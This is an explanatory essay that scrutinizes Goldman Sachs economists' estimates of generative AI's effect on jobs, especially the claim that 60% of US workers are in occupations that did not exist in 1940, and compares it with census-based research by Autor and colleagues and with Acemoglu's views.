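# Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani on AI, new occupations and the lessons of past technologies

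## What the 2023 report argued about jobs

In March 2023, the economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani published an early estimate, written for the investment bank Goldman Sachs, of how generative AI would affect employment. Generative AI means programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code on request. Briggs and Kodnani argued that AI could take over a large part of the work that people now do, and that some workers would lose their jobs to it. They also argued that most of those workers would find other jobs, many of them in new occupations, because that is what happened after earlier technologies. They based the first argument on a count of tasks and the second on history, above all on a study by the economist David Autor and coauthors, from which they took the figure that 60% of today's US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

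Briggs has a doctorate from New York University and was a senior economist at the Federal Reserve Board before joining Goldman Sachs in 2019, according to Marietta College, which hosted a talk by Briggs on AI. Briggs now co-leads the bank's global economics research, according to the Aspen Ideas speaker biography *Joseph Briggs*. Kodnani was also a Goldman economist, and the two later wrote a forecast of AI's effect on GDP, which the bank summarized in *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*.

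*The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* is dated 26 March 2023. Its cover lists four economists, starting with Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, so a bibliography would cite it as Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023). Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth* also credited it to a team led by Hatzius. But only Briggs and Kodnani appear in the title line and sign the text.

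The report is bank research for investors. Goldman advises readers on the cover to treat it as a single factor in an investment decision, and discloses at the back that its analysts' pay depends partly on the bank's profits, including those from investment banking. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Briggs and Kodnani describe their method in enough detail for a reader to follow it. They say their estimates hold "if generative AI delivers on its promised capabilities", and they thought the uncertainty large enough to keep the results out of the bank's baseline forecasts.

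### From tasks to 300 million jobs

Briggs and Kodnani first estimated which tasks AI could automate, using O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks in more than 900 occupations. They judged that AI could automate 13 of its 39 kinds of work activity, including getting information, scheduling, keeping records and checking documents against rules. O*NET also rates the difficulty of tasks from 1 to 7, and they assumed that AI could handle anything up to 4. Under that assumption, AI could evaluate a complicated insurance claim, which is rated 4, but not rule in court on a complicated motion, which is rated 6. They also assumed that AI could not automate occupations whose workers spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labor.

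Briggs and Kodnani measured each occupation's exposure as the share of its workload that AI could do, giving more weight to important and complex tasks. They estimated that about two-thirds of US jobs have some exposure, and that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the workload in most of the exposed occupations. Across the whole workforce, AI could do a quarter of all work tasks. Exposure is 46% in office and administrative support and 44% in legal work, compared with 6% in construction and 4% in maintenance and repair.

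For their global estimate, Briggs and Kodnani adjusted for each country's mix of industries and assumed that AI would not affect farming in emerging economies. They estimated that AI could automate 18% of work worldwide, the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

People often overlook the word "equivalent" in the estimate of 300 million full-time jobs. If four bookkeepers could each hand a quarter of their tasks to AI, together they would add one full-time job to the total, though all four might keep their jobs. The 300 million is a sum of such fractions, so it can't be read as a number of layoffs. Goldman Sachs' public summary, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, cautions that not all of the automated work will turn into layoffs. Some readers still missed the distinction. The trade magazine Chief Investment Officer reported the 25% to 50% of *workload* in exposed occupations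 as 25% to 50% of *workers*, who "could end up replaced by machines".

Briggs and Kodnani's estimate of 25% exposure to AI ranges from about 15% to 35% under the other assumptions they tried. Making the AI much more capable barely raises it. If AI can handle tasks of difficulty 6, exposure rises to only 27%, and it reaches 35% only if robots do physical work. The ceiling seems to come from excluding physical jobs and counting only 13 activities, since improvements in AI don't add activities to the list. This may be why Briggs could still use the same 25% in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), three years and several generations of AI models later.

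### Who counts as replaced

Briggs and Kodnani used a simple rule to estimate how much exposure to AI would lead to displacement, the loss of people's work to a machine or program. If AI could do at least half of a job's weighted tasks, they classed the job as likely to be replaced. If it could do between 10% and 49%, they expected AI to complement the worker, who would keep the job and get more done. Below 10%, they expected no effect. Under this rule, 7% of US employment falls in the group likely to be replaced, 63% in the complemented group and 30% in the unaffected group.

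Briggs and Kodnani adopted these cutoffs "for illustration", and they cite no evidence that employers drop a job at 50% and keep it at 49%. The rule is plausible, because an employer has an obvious reason to give the rest of a job to somebody else once most of its tasks have gone. But the 7% depends heavily on the cutoff, because most exposed occupations are just below it. With a cutoff of 40%, some of the jobs in the complemented group would count as replaced, since the average exposure in both office work and law is above 40%.

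Jobs can also be lost in a way the rule doesn't count. If AI does a third of each clerk's work in an office of 30, no job reaches the 50% threshold, yet 20 clerks can now do the same work. Whether ten people leave depends on whether the office finds more work for them. Briggs and Kodnani acknowledge that the final effects depend on how labor demand and workloads respond to partial savings of labor.

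### Two routes back to work

Briggs and Kodnani expect many of the 7% to find work again eventually, and they describe two ways this could happen.

In the first route Briggs and Kodnani describe, AI creates new occupations directly. They cite information technology as a precedent because it gave rise to web page designers, software developers and digital marketing professionals.

On the second, longer route, workers who keep their jobs produce more with the help of AI. The extra output raises incomes across the economy, people spend more, and whoever sells to them has to hire. Briggs and Kodnani's examples are health care, education and food services, where demand for workers grew as information technology made the country richer. Nurses, teachers and cooks were already working in 1940, so this route can create jobs without new occupations, although Briggs and Kodnani speak of "new occupations"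 on both routes.

Displaced workers could find new jobs through the extra demand created by the productivity gains of workers who were not displaced. This depends on the report's classification of jobs, in which AI complements nine workers for every one it replaces. The gains also have to reach people who will spend them, and those people have to spend them on things that still take human labor. Briggs and Kodnani test neither of these two spending conditions for AI. They rely on the precedent that 60% of workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, from which they infer that new positions account for more than 85% of employment growth since then. But they also include a chart showing that displacement has outpaced the creation of new work since the 1980s, and they concede that AI's direct effect on labor demand could be negative at first.

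### What re-employment does in the growth estimate

In the report's main forecast, Briggs and Kodnani estimate that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US growth in labor productivity (output per hour worked) for ten years, starting roughly when half of businesses have adopted the technology. That would double the recent growth rate, and it is about the size of the boost they find after the electric motor and the personal computer.

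They build the number from three parts: the labor saved by displacing workers, the higher productivity of workers who stay, and an adjustment for displaced workers who find new jobs. For the second, they draw on studies of firms that adopted earlier kinds of AI. Most of these studies found gains of two to three percentage points a year. For the third, they assume that most displaced workers find jobs only slightly less productive than the ones they lost.

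In an invented example, 100 workers make 100 units each, or 10,000 in all. AI replaces seven of them, and the other 93 use it to make the same 10,000 units. Output per worker rises to about 107.5, but seven people are out of work. If all seven then find jobs in which they make 90 units each, total output rises to 10,630 and output per worker falls to 106.3. Their re-employment slightly lowers average productivity but makes the economy 6.3% bigger.

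This is why the estimate rises with displacement, which may look perverse. With no displacement at all, Briggs and Kodnani get a boost of 1.2 points a year (1.3 in their chart), around four-fifths of the baseline 1.5. With much more displacement, they get 2.4. Productivity counts only the hours that people work, so somebody who loses a job and never finds another does not lower it.

GDP depends on how many people work as well as on how much each produces. Briggs and Kodnani estimate that AI could raise annual world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years, but this estimate depends on displaced workers going back to work.

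Briggs and Kodnani never estimate whether displaced workers will find new jobs. In their discussion of the labor market, they "anticipate" that *many* eventually will. In their growth estimate, *most* do, in only slightly less productive positions, and they list this among the "key findings from above" without any calculation in between. More recent research from the same bank suggests a harder transition. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over fare worst.

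### Later versions of the argument

Briggs has since continued to make the case with another Goldman economist, Sarah Dong. Goldman Sachs summarized their first joint version in *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?*, published on 13 August 2025. Briggs and Dong estimated displacement at 6% to 7% of the US workforce, with a range of 3% to 14% under other assumptions. They thought AI was unlikely to cause permanent unemployment by making human labor redundant in many kinds of production. Their reasons were those Briggs and Kodnani had given, that technology creates occupations directly and raises demand indirectly, as the 60% and 85% figures show. They expected unemployment to rise temporarily by about half a percentage point as displaced workers looked for new jobs, and noted that after past technologies this effect had disappeared within two years.

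They returned to the subject in January 2026 with *How Concerned Should We Be About a Job Apocalypse?*. Edwards (2026) reports in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’* that this time they gave the historical figure in reverse, saying that only 40% of today's workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago. They added that more than 6 million Americans work in computer-related occupations that did not exist 30 to 40 years ago, and that another 8 to 9 million have jobs that the gig economy, e-commerce, content creation or video games made possible.

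The January version also contains a condition that Briggs and Kodnani had left unstated. *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, quotes the passage, in which the Goldman economists doubt that any rise in unemployment will be permanent "as long as human labor maintains a competitive advantage" in some parts of production. The condition matters because if AI came to do the new tasks as well and as cheaply as people could, both routes back to work would close, however many new occupations past technologies had created.

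In March 2026 Briggs gave Goldman Sachs a fuller list of the jobs to expect, including electricians and construction workers to build data centers, and jobs for people with AI skills. He also predicted new specialties in fields such as health care, and jobs created more by rising incomes than by any invention. About a million Americans work in jobs of this last kind that emerged over the past 30 years, in pet care, nail salons, tutoring and athletic coaching.

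By June 2026 Briggs had raised the displacement estimate to about 9% of US workers, or 15 million people over ten years, but did not expect them to stay out of work. In a podcast interview for Goldman Sachs, Briggs cited the 85% figure again and said that the US economy creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. Briggs calculated that if AI sped up job creation by just 5%, it would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over ten years. These jobs would offset the displacement if other job losses stayed at their usual level and the displaced workers could do the new jobs. Briggs gave a broader condition, that "we see history repeat itself". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that in October Briggs repeated the 9% as an upper figure and warned that a recession would probably bring the losses forward.

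The historical figures in all these versions come from a single measurement, the 60%. Subtracting it from 100% gives the 40%, and Briggs and Kodnani derived the 85% from it.

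## How the 60% figure was measured and what it shows

Americans who fill in a census form describe their job in their own words. Clerks at the Census Bureau then sort the answers into several hundred occupations, using an index of about 30,000 job titles. When clerks repeatedly see a title that fits no entry, they pass it to managers, who add it to the index's next edition if it is distinct and common enough.

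In 2011 the economist Jeffrey Lin used successive editions of this index as a record of new kinds of work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) extended Lin's method to eight decades in *New Frontiers*, the study behind the 60% figure. They compared each edition from 1940 to 2018 with the one before it, first by computer and then mostly by hand, and removed titles that the bureau had only reworded. For example, they did not count "pilot, aircraft" as new because the index already had "aviator", or "nanny" because it had "governess". That left 28,315 new titles, including airplane designer (1950), mental-health counselor (1970) and cybersecurity analyst (2018).

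Most of the new titles are narrower versions of old ones. In the appendix to the accepted manuscript of *New Frontiers* (2023), the economists explain that by far the most common kind is a specialty within an existing job. For example, the bureau added "clinical psychologist" in 1950, when it already listed "psychologist". A title also counts as new if it adds a new tool or qualification, so "licensed addiction counselor" is new in 2018 although "addiction counselor" was already listed. Car mechanics gained 258 titles in this way, from "carburetor man" in 1940 to "hybrid car mechanic" in 2018. A hybrid car mechanic needs skills that nobody had in 1940, but a mechanic who learns them has not entered a new occupation in the ordinary sense.

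### From job titles to workers

The Census Bureau publishes the number of workers in each occupation but does not count them by job title, so Autor and colleagues had to estimate how many people do new work. They divided employment into 12 broad groups, worked out what share of each group's titles the bureau had added since 1940, and multiplied that share by the group's employment in 2018. The results add up to roughly 60% of all workers. The share is 74% among professionals, the group that gained the most workers, and 46% in production jobs.

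The method assumes that new titles have as many workers, on average, as old ones, which seems doubtful when so many of the new titles are specialties. In a hypothetical group of one million workers and 100 titles, 60 of them new, it would count 600,000 people as doing new work even if only 100,000 were. Extinct titles cause an error in the other direction, because the bureau doesn't systematically remove them and each still counts as old work with an average number of workers.

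The 60% figure also depends on how thoroughly the bureau revises its index, because it is built from a running total of the titles added. The bureau added few titles in 1990 and 2010, apparently for administrative reasons rather than because new work had stopped appearing. The economists therefore avoid comparing the number of additions between decades when they study where new work appears, but this precaution does not apply to the 60% figure.

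Autor and colleagues warn that their employment estimates "should be understood as approximate". They tested the method on the 1940 census, for which they had people's original answers. Occupations with a larger share of new titles had more workers in those titles, but the number of workers rose less than one for one with the share. The relationship was more precise when they only ranked the occupations. So the method seems a decent guide to which occupations have more new work, but a weaker guide to how much there is, which the 60% is supposed to measure.

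### Did the occupations exist in 1940?

Briggs and Kodnani took the 60% figure from *New Frontiers*, a 2022 working paper in which Autor, Chin and colleagues wrote that roughly 60% of employment in 2018 was in "job titles that did not exist in 1940". Briggs and Kodnani changed "job titles" to "occupations".

This small change greatly alters the meaning, because "occupations that did not exist" suggests jobs like software developer, which nobody could have had in 1940. Some of the new titles are like that, but according to the working paper, new work is "not usually fundamentally different from prior work". Its examples are solar electricians, who are electricians with an extra skill, and fingernail technicians, who are beauticians with a specialty.

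Even "job titles that did not exist" is too strong, because a title can be missing from the index if the work was rare. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, four decades before the bureau listed airplane designers. Autor and colleagues point out that there were mental-health counselors before 1970 and sommeliers before 2010, but too few to warrant an entry. In the published version of the study, they instead refer to job titles "added since 1940", which is accurate. MIT News' *Most work is new work, long-term study of U.S. census data shows* keeps the word "occupations" but describes them as having "only emerged widely since 1940", which at least allows for rare earlier cases like the Wright brothers.

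Stated carefully, the claim is that, by a rough estimate, 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs under titles that the Census Bureau had not listed in 1940. This is still evidence that work changes a great deal over a lifetime. It is weaker evidence that people who lose one occupation can count on a new one appearing, since much of the change happened within occupations that already existed.

### A direct count

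In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), Autor, Chin and the same two colleagues found a way to count the workers doing new work. They used confidential answers to the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, in which about 18 million workers described their jobs in 2011 and from 2014 to 2023. A program matched each description to the most similar job title within the same occupation. The economists counted a person as doing new work if that title was new and the match was close enough. They found that 18.3% of workers were in titles added since 1970.

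The 60% and 18.3% figures cover different periods, so the gap between them doesn't mean that the 60% was three times too high. The bureau revised its occupation codes so heavily between 1970 and 1980 that the economists could not match recent answers to the new titles of 1970 or earlier. Airplane designers and mental-health counselors therefore count as new work in the 60% and as old work in the 18.3%.

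A fairer test is to apply the old method to the same titles and years as the direct count. Autor and colleagues did this and got 32.8%, about 1.8 times what they found by counting. The size of the error varies widely between groups:

| Group | New work since 1970, old method | New work since 1970, direct count |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 45% | 7% |
| Professionals | 33% | 18% |
| Production | 29% | 15% |
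| Managers | 30% | 21% |
| Technicians | 39% | 39% |
| Health services | 43% | 54% |
| All workers | 33% | 18% |

Part of the gap exists because the old method gives a new title its full share of workers as soon as it enters the index, when those jobs actually take time to fill. The direct count may also be too low. The economists set a stricter standard for matches to new titles than for matches to old ones, and reclassified some generic new titles as old. Vague answers may also lower the count, since someone who writes only "sales" on the form will probably match an old title whatever they sell.

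Nobody has made a direct count for the whole period since 1940. If the old method exaggerated by the same factor over that period, the true share would be about 33%, not 60%. That is probably too low, because job titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had longer to gain workers, though some will also have lost them. The true share may well lie between 33% and 60%, in which case it's uncertain whether most Americans do new work.

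Autor and colleagues also found that 7.2% of workers in the 1950 census had job titles added since 1930. That two-decade figure implies about the same pace as 18.3% over five decades. They caution against giving the similarity much weight, since employment in new titles is unlikely to grow at a steady rate, but the figures show no sign that new work has been arriving faster in the computer age.

### Where the 85% comes from

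Briggs and Kodnani don't show how they got from the 60% to their 85% of employment growth since 1940, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct. If *s* is employment in 1940 as a share of employment today, then employment has grown by 1 − *s* of today's total, and new work makes up this share of the growth:

0.60 / (1 − *s*)

The result is about 85% if *s* is about 0.29, meaning that for every 29 people who had jobs in 1940, 100 have jobs now. That is an increase of 71, and 60 of the 100 are in new work, which is about 85% of the increase. Replacing the 60% with the 33% from the rough correction above gives about 47%.

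The accounting is sound, but Briggs and Kodnani use it to show that technology "drives employment growth", which it can't do. If American employment had only doubled since 1940, *s* would be 0.5, and the formula would attribute 120% of the growth to new work. The share of growth that new work *caused* could not change this much just because the population grew more slowly.

To estimate how much new work added to employment, we would need to know how many people would have jobs today if the new titles had never appeared. The United States has far more people than it had in 1940, and they need teachers, cooks and nurses and supply the workers for those jobs, with or without new titles. Many people now in new work would presumably have found older kinds of work, perhaps for less pay. Population growth can also create new titles by itself. The bureau adds a title when enough people report it,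 so a specialty too rare to list in a small country can qualify in a larger one.

The formula also counts every new title as a product of technology, though many have no direct technological origin. Tattooer (1950), conference planner (1990) and drama therapist (2018) seem to owe more to changing tastes and rising incomes. In their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify about 28,000 new titles, and it linked 55% to technology. They checked 100 of its answers by hand and agreed with 95. Only about a third of the people in new work in 2011–2023 had technology-linked titles. Technology may have helped create some of the other jobs by making people richer, as Briggs and Kodnani argue, but neither the 60% nor the 85% measures how many.

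A technology-linked job title can also have more than one cause. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in some counties and not in others. Autor and colleagues found that by 1950 the share of workers in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties with these factories than in similar counties without them, though there had been no such difference in 1940. Almost all of the extra new work was linked to technology, but it appeared in those counties because of government spending. The 2024 study tests for cause and effect by using patents to separate technologies that create new work from those that replace workers, but Briggs and Kodnani's 85% isn't based on that test.

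### Who gets new work and what it pays

If displaced workers are to move into new work, it matters who has taken it in the past. Autor and colleagues compared people in the same detailed occupation, industry and county. Workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than high school graduates, a sizable gap when the average is 18.3%. Workers under 30 were the most likely to be in new work and those aged 55 to 64 the least, but the gap was less than one percentage point.

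The kinds of new jobs have changed more than the kinds of people who do them. In 1950, over four in ten workers in new job titles had production or clerical jobs, which paid middling wages. Now over four in ten are professionals or managers. New work for people without four years of college has shifted from factory and office jobs toward health and personal services, which typically pay less.

Office work, the field Briggs and Kodnani consider most exposed to AI, shows the change well. According to the appendix to *New Frontiers*, office workers used to gain new job titles regularly as new machines arrived, such as I.B.M. operator in 1950, Univac operator in 1960 (the Univac was an early computer) and facsimile machine operator in 1990. Since 2000, operators of office machines have gained only a handful of new titles. The newer titles for secretaries, such as medical scheduler, mostly describe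 administrative duties rather than the use of a machine.

People in new job titles earn about 17% more than people in old ones, mostly because new titles are concentrated in well-paid occupations. When Autor and colleagues compared similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county, the premium fell to 1.8%. It was nearly 4% for technology-linked titles and 1% for the rest.

The premium is also larger for recent titles, at almost 5% for those added between 2000 and 2018 and 1.6% for those from 1980 to 2000. Titles from the 1970s pay slightly less than older work. The economists think this is because a new skill is scarce at first and then spreads. Autor said "new work gets old" in MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers*, which gives driving a car and using a word processor as examples of skills that were once scarce. The data can't rule out that the newest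 titles were always going to pay more, or that more able people choose new work. But the premium falls as titles age, whether or not they are linked to technology, which better fits the idea that skills spread.

Autor and colleagues also followed 1.8 million workers from the 1940 census to the 1950 census. Of those who were in new work in 1940, 19% were in new work ten years later, compared with 7% of those who had been in older jobs. Some had stayed where they were, but people with experience of new work were also more likely to move into job titles the Census Bureau had added since 1940.

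## Whether new work has kept pace with displacement

On the first page of the 2023 report, Hatzius and colleagues call it "good news" that new jobs have historically offset displacement. Later in the report, Briggs and Kodnani include a chart in which this holds only until about 1980. They write that since the 1980s technology "has displaced workers at a faster pace than it has created new opportunities". The 60% and 85% figures can't show which account is right, because they combine eight decades into one period and leave out the work that disappeared.

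### Displacement and reinstatement since the war

The chart's data come from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). The two economists broke down the growth of the US wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers, to find out why demand for labor had weakened. They treated production as a set of tasks, each assigned to either people or machines. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, gives the example of a shirt company that has to assign design, knitting, accounting and sales.

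When a machine takes over the knitting, the workers' share of the company's income falls. This is displacement. When the company gives people a task that did not exist before, their share rises, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. The wage bill also depends on how much the economy produces. Suppose the company earns $100,000 after paying for materials and spends $60,000 of it on wages. Automation then cuts the workers' share from 60% to 50%. If cheaper shirts raise the company's income to $130,000, the wage bill still rises to $65,000. If income reaches only $110,000, the wage bill falls to $55,000.

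Acemoglu and Restrepo use industry data to infer when machines take over tasks, which they don't observe directly. After accounting for changes in wages and equipment prices, they count a fall in labor's share of an industry's income as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. If both happen in the same industry at the same time, only the difference shows up, so the method probably understates each of them. It can also mistake other changes for displacement. For example, a company that gains market power and keeps more of its revenue as profit lowers labor's share without automating anything.

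With those reservations, displacement and reinstatement were roughly equal in the first half of the postwar period, but displacement was larger in the second. In an article on a later paper, *Unpacking Skill Bias*, the World Economic Forum (2020) reports that from 1987 to 2016 displacement reduced the demand for labor by 16%, while reinstatement raised it by only 10%. On average, displacement reduced demand by a little more than half a percentage point a year, and new tasks added back about a third of a point.

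American employment still grew after 1987, so in one sense new jobs made up for the lost ones. But reinstatement accounted for only part of this, and the rest had to come from growth in output, as in the shirt company that sells enough extra shirts. This is close to the second of Briggs and Kodnani's routes, in which higher incomes create demand for workers of all kinds. That route had weakened too. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

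Counts of new job titles give conflicting evidence on whether reinstatement slowed. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, calculate from the data behind *New Frontiers* that titles added in the 1980s made up 3.8% of work in 1990, and that titles added in the 1990s made up 11.4% in 2000. In Jeffrey Lin's earlier count, the share fell over the same decade, from 8.2% to 4.4%. The Census Bureau's uneven revisions of its index probably explain much of this.

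### Which technologies create new work

In *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues studied which technologies are followed by new work and which by job losses. They compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation.

The first description is the occupation's job titles in the census index, which stand for what the occupation produces. Patents that resemble these titles count as augmentation innovations, which improve or widen the occupation's output. The second is the occupation's list of tasks in a Labor Department dictionary. Patents that resemble these tasks count as automation innovations, which do what the workers did. A program converted each text into an average of the meanings of its words, so it could match texts that use different words for related things. The economists kept the closest 15% of matches and gave more weight to patents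 that later patents often cited.

A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, for example, counts as augmentation for beauty workers. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counts as automation for mail handlers, and a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat counts as automation for laundry workers. A patent can fall into both groups or neither. The method measures how closely texts resemble each other, and nobody checked whether a given invention put anyone out of work.

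Still, new job titles appeared and employment grew in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents did not lead to new titles, and employment shrank in the occupations they affected. The same occupations tend to receive both kinds, which makes a spurious difference less likely. The results also held when Autor and colleagues tested for cause and effect by using breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to predict later patents. Later demand for an occupation can't have caused those earlier breakthroughs.

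So "technology creates jobs" is too broad a lesson to draw from this study. But the study compares occupations with one another, so it can't detect jobs that automation creates elsewhere by making the whole country richer. Some of its other results support Briggs and Kodnani on this point. New titles appeared faster where population changes raised demand for an occupation's services, and more slowly where Chinese imports reduced it.

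Autor and colleagues also find that automation has reduced employment more strongly since 1980, while the effect of augmentation has not grown. They stress that their measures are too rough for a firm conclusion, but the pattern matches what Acemoglu and Restrepo found using different data.

New work also shifted between occupations at about the same time. Until 1980 it was spread across them much as existing work was, but it then moved from factories and offices to the professions and low-paid services. A typist who lost a job in 1990 could therefore have little chance of getting new work that paid as well, even though the economy had plenty of new work.

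### The dispute with Acemoglu

Briggs and Acemoglu have disagreed about new work since at least June 2024, when Goldman published both their views in *Gen AI*, an issue of its *Top of Mind* series (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024). Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, by 0.53% over ten years, while Briggs predicted 9.2%.

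Briggs attributed about 4.6 points of the gap of almost nine percentage points to the share of tasks that AI would automate. He put that share at 25% of all tasks, while Acemoglu put it at 4.6% because he thought most of the exposed tasks would be too expensive to automate within the decade. Briggs attributed another 2.4 points to new tasks and to displaced workers moving into other jobs, which Acemoglu had left out. The rest came from different estimates of how much AI saves on each task and how much more the remaining workers produce.

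Acemoglu left out new tasks because he thought AI would make existing work cheaper in its first decade, and that new products and scientific discoveries would mostly come later. When the interviewer raised the 60% figure, Acemoglu replied that technology's past impact was "not a law of nature" and depended on what people chose to invent. Briggs objected that economic growth has come mainly from moving workers and capital to new uses, and cited the 60% and 85% figures as evidence.

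Briggs seems right that zero is too low an estimate of how much new work will appear. Even in the weak decades after 1987, new tasks restored well over half of the labor demand that displacement removed. But the same evidence counts against assuming that new tasks will fully offset future displacement.

The two returned to the question in June 2026, in the Goldman Sachs podcast in which Briggs presented the 9% estimate. Acemoglu said that "no general law of economics" makes job creation match job destruction. He said creation exceeded destruction in the 1950s, 1960s and early 1970s, when wages grew even faster than productivity, but has fallen short of it since the late 1970s, with some exceptions. He pointed to men without college degrees, whose wages have stagnated or fallen and who are much less likely to have a job than they used to be.

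Acemoglu expected net job losses of less than 2% to 4% within five years, and said that a repeat of the period since the 1970s, this time in office work, would be enough to cause them. He thought the losses could grow over 10 to 15 years if companies kept investing in AI that replaces workers and neglected AI that helps them. Both economists extrapolate from history, but Briggs uses the last 80 years and Acemoglu roughly the last 45. The later period seems the better guide for a forecast about office software, and Briggs himself compares the coming displacement with that of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

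### How 6% to 7% became 9%

Briggs and Kodnani had reached their original 7% by counting the jobs in which AI could do at least half of the tasks. The later estimates work differently. In January 2026 Briggs and Sarah Dong derived their 6% to 7%, according to Fortune (2026), from a forecast that AI will raise labor productivity by 15% and from the job losses that followed earlier productivity gains. The 9% uses the same forecast:

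15 × 0.6 = 9

Job losses rose by a total of 0.6 percentage points for each 1% that technology added to productivity. 赵's account of Briggs's October 2026 study for a Chinese financial news site, *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度*, gives a range of 0.5 to 0.6 for the whole economy and about 0.6 from industry data. The 9% figure is therefore the top of a range that starts at 7.5%. The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* (2026) also puts the historical effect at about half a point, which gives 7.5%, although the same article reports 9%.

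The estimate rose because Goldman changed how it measures job loss, while the 15% it expected from AI stayed the same. The Miami Herald describes a revised method that counts everyone who loses a job to automation, including those who never show up as unemployed. This is an improvement because the unemployment rate leaves out both displaced workers who find jobs quickly and those who stop looking, even though only the first group has fared well. Unemployment therefore rises by only 0.3 to 0.4 points for each 1% gain in productivity.

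The calculation is partly circular. The 15% comes from the 2023 estimate of 1.5 points a year for ten years, which already assumed that AI would displace 7% of workers. But this makes little difference to the result. Without any displacement, Briggs and Kodnani still expected 1.2 points a year, or about 12% in all, and multiplying that by 0.5 to 0.6 gives 6% to 7%.

A more serious weakness is that the historical relationship comes from ordinary productivity gains, and Briggs applies it to a gain of 15%. An economy that can find new jobs for half a percent of its workers might not do as well with 9%. Briggs answers that the losses will be spread over ten years, so unemployment should rise by less than one percentage point in any one year.

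### Would 5% more job creation be enough?

Briggs responds to the 9% figure by arguing that job creation, at about 30 million a year, would need to rise by only 5% to absorb all 15 million displaced workers over ten years. The arithmetic is correct, but almost any change looks small beside 30 million. Most of those jobs replace others lost in the same year, and the net gain is only about one million. If job creation instead slowed by 5%, that gain would become a loss of half a million jobs a year, before counting anyone displaced by AI.

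Briggs's own research gives reason to worry. In the October study, 赵 reports, each 1% of productivity growth from technology also lowered the hiring rate by about 0.2 points. For a 15% productivity gain, that is a further 3% drag on employment, or around five million jobs. To offset both displacement and slower hiring, the economy would need 20 million extra jobs, and job creation would have to run nearly 7% faster. More importantly, the re-absorption argument depends on job creation speeding up, but hiring slowed after past productivity gains, at least at first.

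Briggs can reply that the effect on unemployment disappeared after about two years. This is stronger evidence that the economy adjusts than the 85% figure, because it follows what happened after particular changes in technology. But it is weaker than it looks, because the unemployment rate also falls when people give up looking for work.

Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the company micro1, offer further support for Briggs. They find that between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year while existing firms lost jobs on balance. In the year it opens, a firm can only add jobs, so part of this result follows from how the jobs are counted. But each year's new firms still had about 80% of their original jobs after five years, and by 1998, firms that had opened since 1978 employed 42% of workers on company payrolls.

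Esposito and Zhang also compared industries by their exposure to automation patents, and found that losses came well before any recovery. By 1982, older firms in the more exposed industries had clearly fallen behind those in less exposed industries. Newer firms in the exposed industries seemed to make up some of the difference by 1998, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Recessions could worsen the gap in timing between job losses and job creation. In Lichtenberg's account of the October study, the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, held steady while the economy grew, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. If half of the 15 million job losses came in a two-year recession, job creation would have to rise by 12.5% in those years to keep up, when employers are least inclined to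 hire.

Even if there were as many new jobs as lost ones, they might be in the wrong places or call for different skills. Lin found that new work clusters in dense cities with many educated workers, and a claims clerk in a small town can't easily take a job that opens in San Francisco. A count of jobs also leaves out their pay. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who appeared on the same podcast as Briggs and Acemoglu, gave the example of taxi drivers. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of their work, knowing the streets, so many more people could do the job. The number of drivers rose, which would count simply as job creation in Briggs's arithmetic, but their wages fell.

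### What happened to displaced workers

In the October study, Briggs examined 25 occupations in which technology had sharply reduced the need for workers, including proofreaders, file clerks, travel agents and bank tellers. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25% in five years, and by nearly 60% among photo processors. Briggs chose them because they were hit hard, so they show how severe displacement can be. Most jobs exposed to AI will probably fare better.

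These occupations shrank mainly because more workers left, rather than because employers didn't replace people who retired. The rate at which workers left rose in 19 of the 25, by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, while hiring fell in only 13, by 0.7 points. The departures include people who quit as well as those who lost their jobs, so some may have left for something better.

Finding out where displaced workers ended up requires following individuals. Fortune reports that the Goldman economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels did this in April 2026, using four decades of data. According to the broadcaster KTVZ, people who lost jobs to technology took about a month longer to find new ones than other displaced workers, and their real earnings fell by more than 3%, while those of other displaced workers barely fell. The earnings of workers displaced by technology then grew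 more slowly for years, and these workers remained more likely to lose another job.

Briggs finds that the damage disappears in two years, while Mei finds that it lasts for ten, partly because they measure different things. Briggs describes the national unemployment rate, which recovers once people have jobs of some kind. Mei and Rindels followed individual displaced workers, many of whom never caught up.

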